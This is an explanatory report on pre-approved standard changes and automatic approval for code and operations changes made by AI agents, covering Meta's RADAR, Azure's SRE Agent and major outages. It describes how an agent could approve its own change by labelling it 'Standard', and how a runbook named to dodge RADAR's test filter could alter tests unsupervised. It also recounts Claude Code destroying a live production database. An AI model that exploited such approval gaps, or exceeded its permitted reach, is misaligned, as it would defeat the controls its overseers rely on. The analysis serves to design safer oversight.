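# Pre-approved standard changes and risk-based automatic approval for changes made by AI agents

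## What is a pre-approved standard change?

A standard change is a low-risk change to a computer service that an organisation has authorised in advance. Staff follow a documented procedure to make the change and do not ask for approval each time. The practice comes from IT service management and was routine long before AI could write usable code. It matters more now because AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, produce changes faster than people can check them. Some companies have gone further and adopted automatic approval, in which a system, rather than a person, authorises each individual change that meets set conditions.

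The live system, which engineers usually call production, is the copy of a service that real users rely on, such as the website that takes orders or the database that runs the payroll. Engineers normally build and test new work on separate copies, and a change is whatever then alters the live one. *Change enablement in ITIL®4*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, quotes ITIL, the main body of guidance in the field, which defines a change as the addition, modification or removal of anything that could affect services, directly or indirectly. The definition is deliberately wide, covering both a one-character edit to a settings file and the replacement of every server in a building.

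Organisations require approval because changes break things that were working. *IT Change Management, 4th Edition* (2026), a guide from the Institute of Internal Auditors, gives the benefits of control as lower risk, less unplanned work, fewer unintended results and better service. Metro State's *Change Management*, a page the Minnesota university wrote for its own staff, lists more practical benefits. Approval keeps unauthorised people out of production, makes someone accountable for each change, and gives the organisation one place to notice that two teams are about to alter the same thing on the same night. The page also lists delayed projects, along with unplanned outages, as symptoms of poor change management. An approval process that holds up good work has therefore failed too, and the standard change exists largely to avoid that failure.

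### The three types of change in ITIL

Most of the vocabulary of change approval comes from ITIL. The name once stood for IT Infrastructure Library, but the newest edition no longer uses that expansion, according to *ITIL (Version 5) Changes Explained* by the industry analyst firm ITSM.tools. The certification company PeopleCert owns ITIL and runs its exams. ITIL is advisory, so each organisation adapts it.

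The normal change is the default. Open Exam Prep's *6.4 Change Enablement*, a study guide for the ITIL exam, gives the example of upgrading a database. The upgrade might go smoothly or take down every application that reads from the database, so somebody has to schedule, assess and authorise it. In ServiceNow, a widely used change-tracking product, a normal change needs two levels of approval, and the possible approvers include colleagues, change managers and an advisory board, according to the product's manual, *Change types* (2024). Metro State's process for normal changes has nine steps, from recording the request to closing the record.

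An emergency change is one that cannot wait, such as a critical security patch or a repair during a major outage. Approvers decide quickly, and the full review comes afterwards.

Standard changes are routine. Open Exam Prep's examples are resetting a password and supplying a standard laptop. A password reset doesn't need its own meeting, because the organisation has already considered the procedure and each reset carries the same small risk.

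Policies do not always follow the three types exactly. The University of North Carolina's *ITS Unit* standard on change management adds a fourth type, "operational" changes, for day-to-day work that needs no outage and does not harm customers. Each organization therefore decides partly for itself where routine work ends and a standard change begins.

### What makes a change standard

Metro State gives four conditions for a standard change. The request must have a defined trigger, the tasks must be well known, documented and proven, authority must be given in advance, and the risk must usually be low.

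The pre-approval applies only when a specified trigger occurs. For a password reset, the trigger might be a request from the account's owner. Without that request, anyone who resets the password is changing another person's account without permission.

The "proven" condition takes time to meet. ServiceNow describes a standard change as one that staff make frequently, by repeatable steps, with a history of success. A procedure written last week has no such history. This suggests that a new kind of change has to go through normal approval for a while before anyone can argue for making it standard.

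Approving a change in advance means that a reviewer has examined the procedure itself. Metro State requires its change managers to have reviewed and approved the documented process. It also warns that "normal" and "standard" changes sound alike but receive very different amounts of scrutiny. The work of approval then depends on how many kinds of change an organisation has, and hardly at all on how often staff make each one. One review of the password procedure covers ten resets or ten thousand. Because nobody reviews the individual case, the approval is reliable only to the extent that staff follow the procedure the reviewer read.

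Metro State requires only that the risk of a standard change be usually low, while UNC describes it as "usually low and always well understood". UNC's wording is stricter because it excludes changes that nearly always go well but occasionally go badly for reasons nobody knows, which Metro State's risk requirement would allow.

A standard change needs no individual approval, but it is still recorded. In ServiceNow's product, it begins as a change request, which staff can raise from a catalogue of approved templates, and it skips sign-off by colleagues and authorisation by the board. The change management team controls what counts as standard by deciding which templates the catalogue holds. Under Metro State's newer guidance, *Change Enablement*, the university records every change in its configuration management system, the database of what it runs and how the parts connect. The guidance says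 that staff often handle standard changes as service requests, like any other routine call for help. The record is useful when something fails, because an engineer looking for the cause of an outage first wants to know what changed in the previous hour, and a pre-approved change can be the cause as easily as any other.

### From change management to change enablement

A change authority is the person or group entitled to authorise a given type of change. For many years the best-known one was the change advisory board, a group of technical and business staff who review proposed changes. The board was meant to give advice, but Karu (2023), who worked on that year's revision of the ITIL practices, wrote that organisations often "sadly and wrongly" turned it into a change approval board, and that people came to see the whole discipline as something that slowed work down. Some organisations' documents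 mix the two roles. UNC's body is called the "Change Approval Advisory Board", and ServiceNow's standard workflow for a normal change includes a step in which the board authorises the work.

ITIL 4, released in 2019, tried to correct this, and the practice was renamed twice in the process. Earlier editions had called it change management. The first ITIL 4 book called it change control, a name many IT teams disliked. Atlassian, which sells software for IT teams, quotes Axelos, the company that then ran ITIL, as saying that readers had taken the name to mean controlling changes or teams, when Axelos had meant controlling the rate of changes. The name then became change enablement.

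The more important revision was to who can approve a change. According to ITSM.tools' *Change Enablement in ITIL 4*, one of the most common misconceptions about the previous edition is that every change had to go to the board. Under ITIL 4, it explains, the change authority may be a delegated team, a review by colleagues, or business managers where the risk is high. It may also be an automated step in the pipeline, the chain of programs that tests and releases software. This is an analyst's interpretation, but Karu similarly writes on ITIL's own site that an organisation can skip many formal steps, or automate them fully, where a single team can analyse and deliver a change with little effect on others.

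Metro State's two pages show what the revision meant at one institution. Under the older page, the advisory board reviewed every normal change, including low-risk ones. Under the newer page, the board "may provide expert advice for high-impact changes", and the university encourages peer review or automated testing for authorising the rest.

PeopleCert announced the next edition, ITIL (Version 5), in January 2026. Its definition of change enablement has barely changed: the practice still consists of assessing risks properly, authorising changes and managing a schedule, so that as many changes as possible succeed. *ITIL Foundation (Version 5), what's new?*, by Jouravlev and Griffith, two of the edition's architects, describes the introductory book as "AI-native" but leaves the full guidance on each practice to separate practice guides. Any answer about AI and change approval would have to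 appear in those guides. In ITSM.tools' *ITIL (Version 5) Explained*, Jouravlev said that the guides would be updated in the second half of 2026 and that the updates would add "established AI use" to selected practices, but did not name the practices.

As of early December 2026, no ITIL Version 5 guide to change enablement appeared to have been published. ITSM.tools' *ITIL (Version 5) Management Practices Explained* still listed the guides as due in the second half of the year. ITIL v5 Compass' *Change Enablement*, a set of unofficial study notes, still describes the standard change as a low-risk, pre-authorised type. This is to be expected, but the notes are weak evidence. PeopleCert has also published a separate book on AI governance, outside the core guidance.

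The closest thing to a worked example is *ITIL 5, AI, and the New Shape of Change Enablement* (Alstrom, 2026), a post by a member of PeopleCert's online community. Alstrom imagines a small IT team preparing to update a business application. An AI assistant prompts the team to think through the risks, produces a checklist for undoing the update and drafts a message to users. The team corrects and completes all of this, and the AI neither approves nor makes the change. ITIL has so far offered little beyond general principles to organisations whose agents already make changes and sometimes approve them.

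### Software changes and the arrival of agents

Programmers use their own terms for the same events. A pull request, which Meta calls a "diff", is a proposed code change that its author submits for checking. Merging a pull request, which Meta calls "landing", adds it to the shared main copy of the code. A revert is a later change that undoes a merged one. A production incident is a failure or degradation of the live service. A coding agent is an AI agent that writes code, usually tests it, and submits the result as a pull request.

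Merging a change is not quite the same as releasing it to users. At Meta, a colleague typically reviews a change and automated tests check it, and then it reaches users in stages while engineers watch the logs and stand ready to roll it back (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026, *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*). Review by a colleague is the step closest to approval in ITIL, and the one that depends on a person having time to read the change.

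Meta's coding agent RACER is an example of an agent that submits changes to that step. A developer gives it a well-defined chore, such as removing dead code or fixing a broken test, and it works from a runbook. In IT, a runbook is generally a fixed set of instructions for one kind of task. At Meta, it is a pre-configured prompt for the agent. RACER writes the change in an isolated environment, runs its checks and submits a diff. At the time of the study, about 3,000 of its diffs landed each week, 59% of them without any human revision.

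The same paper reports that, over one year, the amount of significant code in each human-landed diff rose by 105.9%, and the number of diffs per developer per month rose by 51%. Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the increase in diffs to AI agents. If the two averages describe the same body of work, which the paper does not quite establish, each developer was sending out about three times as much code as a year earlier. Review did not keep up, as the share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell and some large groups had thousands waiting.

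Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has reported steeper growth over a shorter time, from an average of around 2,500 merged changes a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 as of September (Anthropic, 2026). Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, gives the same figures for the company's monorepo, the single repository that holds much of its code.

In *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes Anthropic's own chart of the data, which shows about 3,000 merges per weekday in late May and about 17,000 in early September, with a peak of 30,401 on 9 September. The September figure of 30,000 therefore looks like the height of a very busy day, and merges on an ordinary weekday grew closer to sixfold than twelvefold. The counts also cover changes from every source without separating agents from people, although Willison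 quotes an engineer on the project who called Claude "by far the heaviest user" of the company's new system for storing code.

Even the lower figure is far more than reviewers could read. If each change took only five minutes to check, 17,000 changes a day would take about 1,400 hours, or the full working day of about 177 people.

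## Can a change written by an AI agent count as a standard change?

An organisation can approve a standard change in advance because it knows what the steps will be. It knows much less about a change that an AI agent writes, since the same agent with the same instructions may produce something different each time. An agent that only starts a fixed procedure, such as restarting a server, can meet the conditions for a standard change fairly easily. An agent that writes new code mostly cannot, and companies that approve such code without human review usually rely on automatic checks of each change.

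An AI agent's code can vary widely between runs, even when the task, model and settings are the same. Mehta (2026), in *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*, examined 90 attempts by coding agents to build the same web application from one detailed specification. Seven of the attempts used the same model and settings, and all seven scored between 38 and 42 out of 42 for function. Yet the programs ranged from about 790 to 1,320 lines, spread over 10 to 17 files, so someone who had read one would have learned little about the code in the next.

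Engineers used to reduce this variation by lowering a model's "temperature", the setting that controls how random its choice of words is. Mehta points out that several recent models no longer accept a lower setting. Asking the model to reason for longer helped. With a newer model set to higher effort, all six basic runs scored 42, although the code still differed from run to run.

On harder work, the result can also change from run to run. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ran five agents five times each on 50 professional tasks. Depending on the agent, 18% to 46% of the tasks moved between pass, partial credit and fail. The 46% figure is uncertain, because the same agent's results varied on only 25% of a larger set of 87 tasks. These tasks are also much harder than the routine changes that companies consider for pre-approval, on which agents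 should be more consistent.

### Approving a class and checking each change

Standard changes rely on class approval, in which one review of a procedure covers every later use of it. Atlassian gives the example of replacing a failing router with an identical working one. AWS's *Now enable auto-approval of change requests and expedite changes* (2021) describes a product feature based on the same idea. Administrators could set up a template for a known, less risky change, such as a restart, and let requests made from it run without approval. A change freeze, when an organisation holds back changes, still stopped these requests, according to AWS's *Controlling access to auto-approval runbook workflows*. AWS closed the product to new customers in November 2025.

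Class approval also exists for code. *Chrome Large Scale Changes* describes how Chromium, the project behind the Chrome browser, handles edits that touch many parts of its code. Developers can ask a committee for a single global approval of "safe or trivial changes of any size".

With per-change approval, a system checks each change as it arrives and authorises it if it passes, without anyone having vouched for how it was made. This suits agents better because the checks apply to what the agent produced. However, the approval is only as good as the checks, and the organisation has to run them for every change.

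In ITIL's terms, per-change approval looks like a normal change with a program as its change authority, which ITIL 4 appears to allow. It is easy to confuse with class approval because no person decides about the individual change in either case. Class approval requires evidence that the procedure is fixed and proven, while per-change approval requires evidence that the checks catch bad changes.

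Some tools approve changes based on the label alone. Atlassian's *How change management works in Jira Service Management* describes a ready-made rule that approves any request whose change type is set to "Standard". If an agent can set that field and nobody has tightened the rule, it can get its own change approved by selecting "Standard".

### How Meta's RADAR sorts changes by source

RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) is Meta's system for landing lower-risk changes without waiting for a human reviewer. It uses both kinds of permission and chooses between them mainly based on where a change came from. Adams and colleagues describe four sources.

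A codemod is an automated rewrite of code across many files, such as replacing every call to an old function with a call to the new one. A deterministic codemod follows fixed rules and uses no language model. Meta reviews and approves the codemod itself, and the diffs it produces then land without a risk score or an AI review. Meta calls this "Blanket AutoAccept", and it is the closest thing in RADAR to a standard change.

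In an AI-generated codemod, a language model writes each edit. The edits vary with the surrounding code and the model's output, so Meta does not approve them as a class. Each diff must follow a set of fixed rules, stay within a limit on its Diff Risk Score (a machine-learned estimate of how likely the diff is to cause harm), and pass a code review by an AI. A diff that fails any of these checks goes to a person.

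The diffs that Meta's RACER agent writes go through the same three layers, but the runbook behind them has to qualify first. Over the previous 60 days, it must have caused no production incidents, had few reverts and few human rejections, and landed enough diffs to make those figures meaningful. Adams and colleagues do not give the thresholds for reverts, rejections or landed diffs. Each runbook also has its own risk-score limit and a daily cap, from 10 diffs up to 2,000 for high-volume runbooks with good records.

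A denylist permanently blocks particular runbooks that have caused incidents or deal with sensitive areas. RADAR also rejects runbooks whose names contain certain words, such as "test", so that agents don't alter the testing system unsupervised. This filter is crude, and a runbook called "repair flaky checks" might well get past it.

RADAR first checks whether a human author is eligible. The author must have either an eligible job or more than 10 committed diffs in the past year, and must also be linked to an on-call rotation, the group of engineers who respond when something breaks. Software engineering interns must have worked at the company for at least 60 days. A diff that passes the remaining checks can ship at once, and a colleague reviews it afterwards. If the diff also passes a stricter second round of checks, that review can be waived.

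The table simplifies the one that Adams and colleagues give.

| | Deterministic codemod | AI-generated codemod | RACER runbook | Human author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What Meta vets beforehand | The codemod | The codemod's configuration | The runbook | The author's role, on-call link and time at Meta |
| AI review of each diff | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limit on risk score | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
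| Track record required | No | No | Yes, 60 days | No |
| Daily cap | No | No | Yes | No |
| Exclusions | Standard | Standard | Standard, plus denylist | Standard, plus certain files |

The standard exclusions keep some code out of RADAR altogether, including open-source code, code that needs additional reviews, and code in scope for the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX). This US law on financial reporting requires companies to keep effective controls over the systems that produce their accounts. Auditors commonly expect to see that one person made a change to such a system and another approved it, so even a harmless edit could be a problem if nobody approved it.

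The paper is slightly inconsistent about track records. In the table, AI-generated codemods need no risk history, but in the text, only sources with an established record of safe landings can join. Perhaps Meta checks a codemod's record once, when the codemod joins, and a runbook's record continuously, but the paper doesn't explain this.

Under the runbook rules, two runbooks that make identical edits can be treated differently because one has a history of reverts. Under ordinary change management, they would be the same procedure and belong to the same class. Copying a blocked runbook under a new name should not help its owner much, since the copy would have no landed diffs and would have to land the minimum number under human review.

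### Agents that operate live systems

RADAR deals with code, which engineers can test before it reaches users, but an operations agent acts directly on the live system. Microsoft sells one for its Azure cloud, called the Azure SRE Agent (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping services running).

A parameterised procedure is a fixed set of steps with blanks to fill in, such as which server to restart or how many extra copies of a program to run. For example, a website's security certificate expires on a known date, so the trigger for renewing it can be "30 days before expiry". The renewal steps are the same each time, the organisation has probably done them for years, and the only blank is the name of the site. An agent that fills in the blank and starts the procedure meets all four of Metro State's conditions: a defined trigger, known and proven tasks, authority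 given in advance, and usually low risk.

Suppose the agent writes a new fix, such as a script to clear a jammed queue of customer orders. The trigger is "something is wrong with orders", which could cover almost anything. Nobody has documented or proven the steps, because the agent has just invented them, and nobody can say how risky they are before reading them. An organisation can therefore approve only the agent in advance. Microsoft describes this when it refers to "pre-approved sub-agents" that carry out repeatable infrastructure tasks automatically. It resembles giving a trusted engineer standing permission to fix things, which may be reasonable but isn't a standard change.

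Many cases fall in between because the action is familiar but the agent has chosen it. Microsoft's *Execute mitigations* presents this as an advantage over scripts, because the agent might respond to the same symptom with a restart in one case and extra capacity in another. In its example, memory use on a live service reaches 94% in the middle of the night. The agent finds that nobody has released new code recently and that a restart fixed a similar problem before, so it proposes a restart. The restart is a known procedure, but the agent proposes it based on its own diagnosis.

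An organisation could fix this by writing down the trigger, for example "restart this service if memory stays above 90% for ten minutes, at most once in six hours". The change would then qualify as standard, but a script could do almost everything the agent would be doing.

Microsoft blocks the agent from running delete commands, accessing Key Vault (where Azure customers keep passwords and certificates), or modifying locked resources. The agent can run any other Azure command that its permissions allow. These limits rule out some of the worst outcomes but don't make the agent's steps more predictable.

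The agent can either ask a person to approve each action or act autonomously, without approval. Microsoft's *Run modes* advises customers to begin with approval, watch for two to four weeks, and then switch the patterns they consistently approve to autonomous mode. This is an informal version of Meta's runbook test, with no minimum number of cases and no rule about incidents. The page also recommends human approval for production incidents, but it lists autonomous as the default for an incident response plan, so customers must change the default to follow that advice.

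### Removing dead code by script and by agent

Dead code is code that a program no longer uses. Suppose a retailer has stopped taking orders by fax, but its software still contains a function for formatting them.

Large companies have used programs to remove dead code for years. Meta's *Automating dead code cleanup* (2023) describes SCARF, a system that combines static analysis, which examines the code without running it, with dynamic analysis, which observes the code as it runs. SCARF then creates change requests to delete the dead code. Google's similar tool, Sensenmann, was submitting over 1,000 deletions a week by 2023 and had removed nearly 5% of the company's C++ code, according to Norman (2023).

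The retailer could write a simple script of this kind that searches the code for any mention of the function, searches 90 days of usage records, and deletes the function if both searches find nothing. A reviewer can read that rule and question it, for example by asking whether 90 days is long enough. If the old function also feeds an annual tax report, the script will wrongly delete it. The script will make the same mistake with every yearly job, but changing 90 to 400 corrects it for all of them. Once the reviewer is satisfied with the rule, class approval makes sense.

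With an agent, the retailer would write a runbook such as "remove unused code, run the tests and submit the result". On Monday the agent deletes the fax function. On Tuesday, given a similar function, it also deletes a helper that looks unused and tidies a nearby condition. Both changes may be fine, but a reviewer who approved the runbook cannot know about the helper.

Under RADAR's rules, the agent's change would take a longer route. The system would check the runbook's 60-day record and daily cap, as well as the denylist. It would then apply the standard exclusions, the risk score and the AI reviewer, which treats removing dead code as a safe kind of change. The change would then land if nobody rejected it during a set waiting period.

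The agent isn't necessarily more dangerous than the script. It might read a comment above the function that mentions the tax report and leave the code alone, which the script could not do. But if the agent does make the mistake, adding a sentence about yearly jobs to the runbook doesn't guarantee that it will apply that sentence every time. Approval in advance requires predictability, and the script is more predictable.

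Teams can still require review for predictable changes. Norman says Google's tool sent its deletions out for code review, even though a program had identified the dead code.

A team could also combine the two by having the agent write the script and a person review it and approve it as a class. The agent would then play no part in the individual deletions, and the script would be as fixed as one that an engineer wrote by hand. Of all the ways to turn an agent's work on code into a standard change, this seems to me to fit ITIL's conditions best.

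### Is an instruction to an agent a procedure?

The argument against treating runbooks as standard procedures is that an instruction describes the desired result and leaves the agent to work out the steps, so the reviewer approves the instruction without seeing those steps. Writing the steps into the instruction only partly solves this, because agents do not always follow them.

Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, tested four models on a set of written business procedures. When the models received the whole procedure at the start, the smallest one averaged 20 different action sequences per type of task. On a task about vetting business customers, 31% to 49% of correct answers, depending on the model, came from runs that bypassed the procedure. An agent upgrading a database could similarly skip the backup and still succeed, and nobody would notice until an upgrade failed.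 *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that varying action sequences complicate compliance audits, even when the agent reliably gets the right result.

People do not follow procedures perfectly either. *Separation of Skilling Context for Standard Operating Procedure-based Agents* (2026) observes that written procedures are rarely complete and rely on what experienced staff know. Its example is a rule that expenses above $250 need a manager's approval, which leaves an agent unsure about a claim for exactly $250. ITIL's documented procedures have presumably always had gaps like this. But an experienced employee tends to fill the gap the same way each time, and colleagues can ask how.

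Schabert and Peters also gave agents the procedure one step at a time, releasing each step only after the agent reported finishing the previous one. The share of runs that followed the procedure rose from 76–95%, depending on the model, to 95–99%. That test was lenient, since a run passed if the agent used at least half of the expected tools. When the test required every expected tool, two of the larger models did slightly worse when given single steps. The three larger models also lost 2.5 to 4.7 percentage points of accuracy.

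The best reply to the argument is that ITIL calls for proven procedures, and a track record is a kind of proof. Users care whether the service works, and Mehta's seven programs worked about equally well despite their different code. On this view, a runbook with thousands of successful runs should be approved, whatever steps the agent takes.

A longer clean record is stronger evidence of safety. If n changes have landed without an incident, and each carried the same independent risk, one can be 95% confident that the true incident rate is below about 3/n. After 300 clean changes, the rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean 20 incidents a day at RADAR's highest cap of 2,000 diffs a day. After 60,000 clean changes, the upper limit falls to one incident every ten days at the same volume. The true rate is probably well below these limits, but a short record isn't enough to establish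 that. This is a good reason for Meta to keep checking each diff.

An agent's track record under human review may also partly reflect the reviewers' work. At the time of Meta's study, people had revised 41% of the RACER diffs that landed. Once a runbook's diffs land automatically, fewer people look at them, so a low rate of human rejection becomes weaker evidence of their quality.

A track record earned with one model can also be a poor guide to the next. In Mehta's study, first-attempt failures in packaging the application for deployment fell from 21 of 26 runs with one version of Claude Opus to 6 of 24 with the next, but failures in getting it running on a developer's own machine rose from 1 of 26 to 10 of 24. None of the four runbook criteria that Adams and colleagues list restarts the 60-day record when Meta changes the model or edits the prompt, so for some weeks afterwards the record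 would mostly describe the old version. An organisation that relies on track records should probably reset them after such a change, just as it would review a procedure again after rewriting it.

A long record can therefore meet Metro State's condition that risk is usually low. The University of North Carolina's stricter wording also requires the risk to be "always well understood", which a record cannot establish because it shows how often things went wrong but not why.

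PyTorch (2026), the team behind a widely used machine-learning library, has suggested a different basis for approval. It does not accept unreviewed AI-generated code in its main repository, but it would consider such code if it came with a human-reviewed verifier, a program that checks whether the code's output is correct. A person would approve the verifier once, and how the agent wrote the code would not matter. This only works where a program can check everything that matters, as it can for sorting a list but not for most changes to a live service. PyTorch also plans its own version of RADAR, but only for maintainers who can already approve changes to the files involved.

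## How is the possible damage of a change, its blast radius, measured?

The blast radius of a change is how much harm it could do if it goes wrong. A track record gives little idea of how bad the worst failure could be. Blast radius has no standard unit, and organisations estimate it from things they can check beforehand, such as which files a change touches, what depends on them and whether anyone can undo the change. These estimates all have gaps, and some of the largest recent outages began with a change that the company had treated as routine.

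### Why approval rules need both chance and harm

Expected harm is the chance of a failure multiplied by the harm it would do. Suppose one agent corrects help pages, and one edit in 20 misleads 20 readers. Another agent closes old customer accounts, and one run in 100,000 deletes the records of all 100,000 customers. Both have an expected harm of one person per change, but the company might not survive losing every customer's records, while it can apologise for a misleading help page.

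The one-in-100,000 figure would also be very hard to establish. By the 3/n rule, the company would need about 300,000 runs without a failure to be confident of it. Harm is easier to bound, since the company can count the customers in the database. An approval rule should therefore limit the chance of failure and the possible harm separately, so that a good record never justifies approving a change that could cause a ruinous loss.

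A rule based on harm alone would require too much human review. Almost any edit to payment software might in theory stop payments, so a person would have to review even corrections to code comments.

Meta's RADAR limits the chance of failure with a risk score, and limits the possible damage with exclusions that apply whatever the score, such as the one for systems that produce the company's accounts. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP03 Augment change management to accommodate technical improvements and business requirements* similarly recommends classifying each change by its technical scope and, separately, by its business impact. That guidance covers changes to agents themselves, but the same reasoning applies to changes made by agents. For example, changing one digit in a price list is a tiny technical change that could have a large business impact.

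### What makes a failed change harmful

The most obvious factor is how many people and systems depend on the changed part. A fault in a login service can lock users out of every product that relies on it, while a fault in the office lunch menu page inconveniences only the people in one building.

The possible damage also depends on whether the change and its effects can be undone. If an agent's code sends every customer the wrong invoice, reverting the code prevents more wrong invoices but doesn't recall the ones already sent. Teams often find out too late that their rollback doesn't work. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows*, also about changes to agents, advises testing rollback procedures every quarter.

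Changes that affect data, access rights or money need special care because the damage tends to remain after the fault is fixed. Restarting a server doesn't restore deleted records or reverse a payment. A mistake in an access rule can also go unnoticed for a long time, since the service may work normally while strangers read private files.

The speed of a rollout matters because it determines how far a fault spreads before anyone notices. Suppose a service runs on 1,000 servers and engineers need ten minutes to spot a problem. A bad change that reaches one server a minute breaks about ten servers in that time, while one that reaches every server in the first minute breaks all 1,000.

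The possible damage from an agent that acts on live systems also depends on what else its credentials (the passwords, keys or tokens that let a program act on a system) can reach. If an agent only submits pull requests, reviewers and automatic checks can examine exactly what it proposes, but if it holds a credential for the live system, the possible harm includes everything that credential permits, whether or not anyone asked for it.

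### Lists of protected files and risky operations

The simplest way to estimate a change's blast radius is to check whether it touches any file on a list of important ones. On GitHub, where many companies store their code, a file called CODEOWNERS names the people responsible for particular parts of a project, and a company can require their approval for any change there. Vercel, a web hosting company, uses such a list for its largest repository and also treats any pull request that touches 100 or more files as high risk, according to its *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*.

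At Vercel, a language model sorts the remaining changes by risk. It labels changes to authentication, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure as high risk, and changes to styling, tests, documentation and switched-off features as low risk.

Checking a change against a list like this takes little compute and gives predictable results, but the list covers only the files that somebody thought to include. The number of files is also a rough guide, since renaming a function in 300 places may be harmless while a one-line edit to a setting may do damage. Vercel's model defaults to "low" if it finds no evidence of risk in the changed code, so it can miss a danger in another program that relies on that code. It labels 93% of data-integrity changes as high risk. Some of the other 7% may be harmless, but the protected list or other checks have to catch any that aren't.

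Another common approach is to classify changes by type of resource and operation. A rule might let agents create test servers but forbid them to delete databases, and some policy tools also add up a weighted score for a whole infrastructure plan. This works well when an operation's name describes its effect, which isn't always the case.

The engineer Alexey Grigorev gives an example from February 2026 in his newsletter post *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (alexeyondata). He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up a website with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources. Terraform lists the resources it manages in a "state file". Grigorev had changed computers and left that file behind, so Terraform treated the existing systems as missing and began creating duplicates. He told the agent to delete the duplicates.

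While the agent was working, Grigorev copied over the old Terraform folder. The agent unpacked it, which replaced the current state file with one describing the live systems of a separate course platform. It then ran Terraform's "destroy" command, which would have removed some duplicates if the state file had not changed. Instead, the command deleted the platform's network, its automatic snapshots and its database, which held two and a half years of students' work. AWS restored the data about 24 hours later from a snapshot that Grigorev could not see in his own account.

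A rule that blocked every "destroy" command would have prevented this, but it would also have blocked ordinary clean-up. A rule that allowed the command for duplicates would have needed to check the state file when the agent ran the command. Grigorev blames himself for relying too much on the agent, and he now reviews every plan and runs the commands himself.

### Dependency maps

A dependency map records which systems rely on which others. Teams can build one from the code or from records of programs calling each other. To estimate how far a change could reach, they start at the changed part and count everything that relies on it, directly or indirectly. If three services use a database, and a different set of four programs uses each service, a fault in the database could affect 15 programs, including the three services.

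Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had an outage in November 2025 that such a count would probably have missed. Its engineers had changed the permissions on a database system so that users could see the details of tables they could already read (Cloudflare, 2025). They meant the change to make the system safer and more reliable.

Another program regularly queried that database for a list of columns and used the result to build a file for detecting bots. The query didn't specify which part of the database to search. After the permission change, the result included columns from a second set of tables, and the file grew beyond the 200 entries that Cloudflare's traffic software could handle. Cloudflare rebuilt the file every five minutes and sent it to every machine on its network, where the software failed. Customers began seeing errors within half an hour of the change. Most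 traffic recovered about three hours later, and Cloudflare called it the company's worst outage since 2019.

The approval of this change missed a dependency. A good dependency map might have shown that the bot-detection program read from the database, but it would not normally record the assumption behind the query, that it would return only one set of tables. An engineer looking at the permission change alone would have had little reason to consider bot detection.

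Dependency maps also tend to leave out systems outside the company. When Google Cloud failed in June 2025, the website-hosting service of GitLab, which hosts code for other companies, went down completely because it stored its files with Google, according to GitLab's *Incident Review*. GitLab could include Google in its own map, but a Google engineer assessing a change could not trace every product that customers had built on Google Cloud.

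### Staged release

Staged release can limit harm without an exact estimate of it. Engineers release a change to a small group first, often called a canary, and watch for problems before releasing it more widely. If the canary is 1% of users and a fault appears there, engineers can stop the release before it reaches the other 99%.

A staged rollout protects people only if the change goes through the stages. CrowdStrike, a security company whose software runs deep inside Windows, learned this in July 2024. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. New code for the company's "sensor", the program on each customer's machine, went first to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay a version or two behind. Smaller files that describe suspicious behaviour, which CrowdStrike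 classed as configuration data and "not code", had no such stages.

On 19 July, one of these files caused the sensor to look for a 21st input when its code supplied only 20, and Windows crashed. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), earlier checks missed the fault because the tests and previous files had all used a wildcard, a setting that matches anything, in the 21st position, so the sensor had never tried to read the missing value. The automatic validator checked the files on the incorrect basis that all 21 inputs would be there.

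CrowdStrike released the file partly because earlier ones had succeeded, but there had been only four, and none had used the part that failed.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then more than eight million devices had crashed, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. If CrowdStrike had released the file to 1% of devices first and caught the fault there, about 80,000 would have crashed. Withdrawing the file didn't repair the machines that had already crashed, and it took until 29 July for about 99% of Windows sensors to be back online. CrowdStrike had approved the file under a class that didn't account for how fast a change spreads, because it treated configuration as safer than code. It has since added release stages for these files.

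Google Cloud failed worldwide in June 2025 despite a staged release. Google's final incident report, reproduced in Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), traces the outage to Service Control, a program that checks whether each request is authorised and within its quota. Google had released new code for it region by region from 29 May, but the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy arrived. None arrived during the release, so every stage passed without testing that part.

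On 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the system. Google's early summary, on the status page for its office products, called it an invalid automated quota update (Google, 2025). Google's databases copied the policy around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed in every region. Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and had switched off the faulty code after 40 minutes. In one of the largest regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded a database, and recovery took up to two hours and 40 minutes. The outage affected Gmail, Google Drive and dozens of cloud products.

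The missing factor was again speed, this time how fast data spread. Google had rolled out the code slowly, but the policy data that triggered it spread almost instantly. Google promised afterwards to spread such data gradually, even when the business needs it everywhere at nearly the same time.

In the Cloudflare outage, the effects of a permission change reached every machine even though the company was making the change gradually. At first only part of the database produced the bad file, so every five minutes the network received either a good file or a bad one. The network failed, recovered and failed again, and Cloudflare's engineers suspected an attack.

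Staged release also can't catch faults that take a long time to appear. The dead-code script that deleted a function needed for a yearly tax report would pass any stage that ended before the next report. Staged release gives little protection against deletions, since the customers in the first 1% still lose their data.

### What the agent's credentials can reach

A team can estimate a credential's reach by listing every action it permits and identifying the worst. The list can be short, because cloud providers and other services usually let customers limit a token to one project or kind of action. But an agent may use a credential nobody meant to give it.

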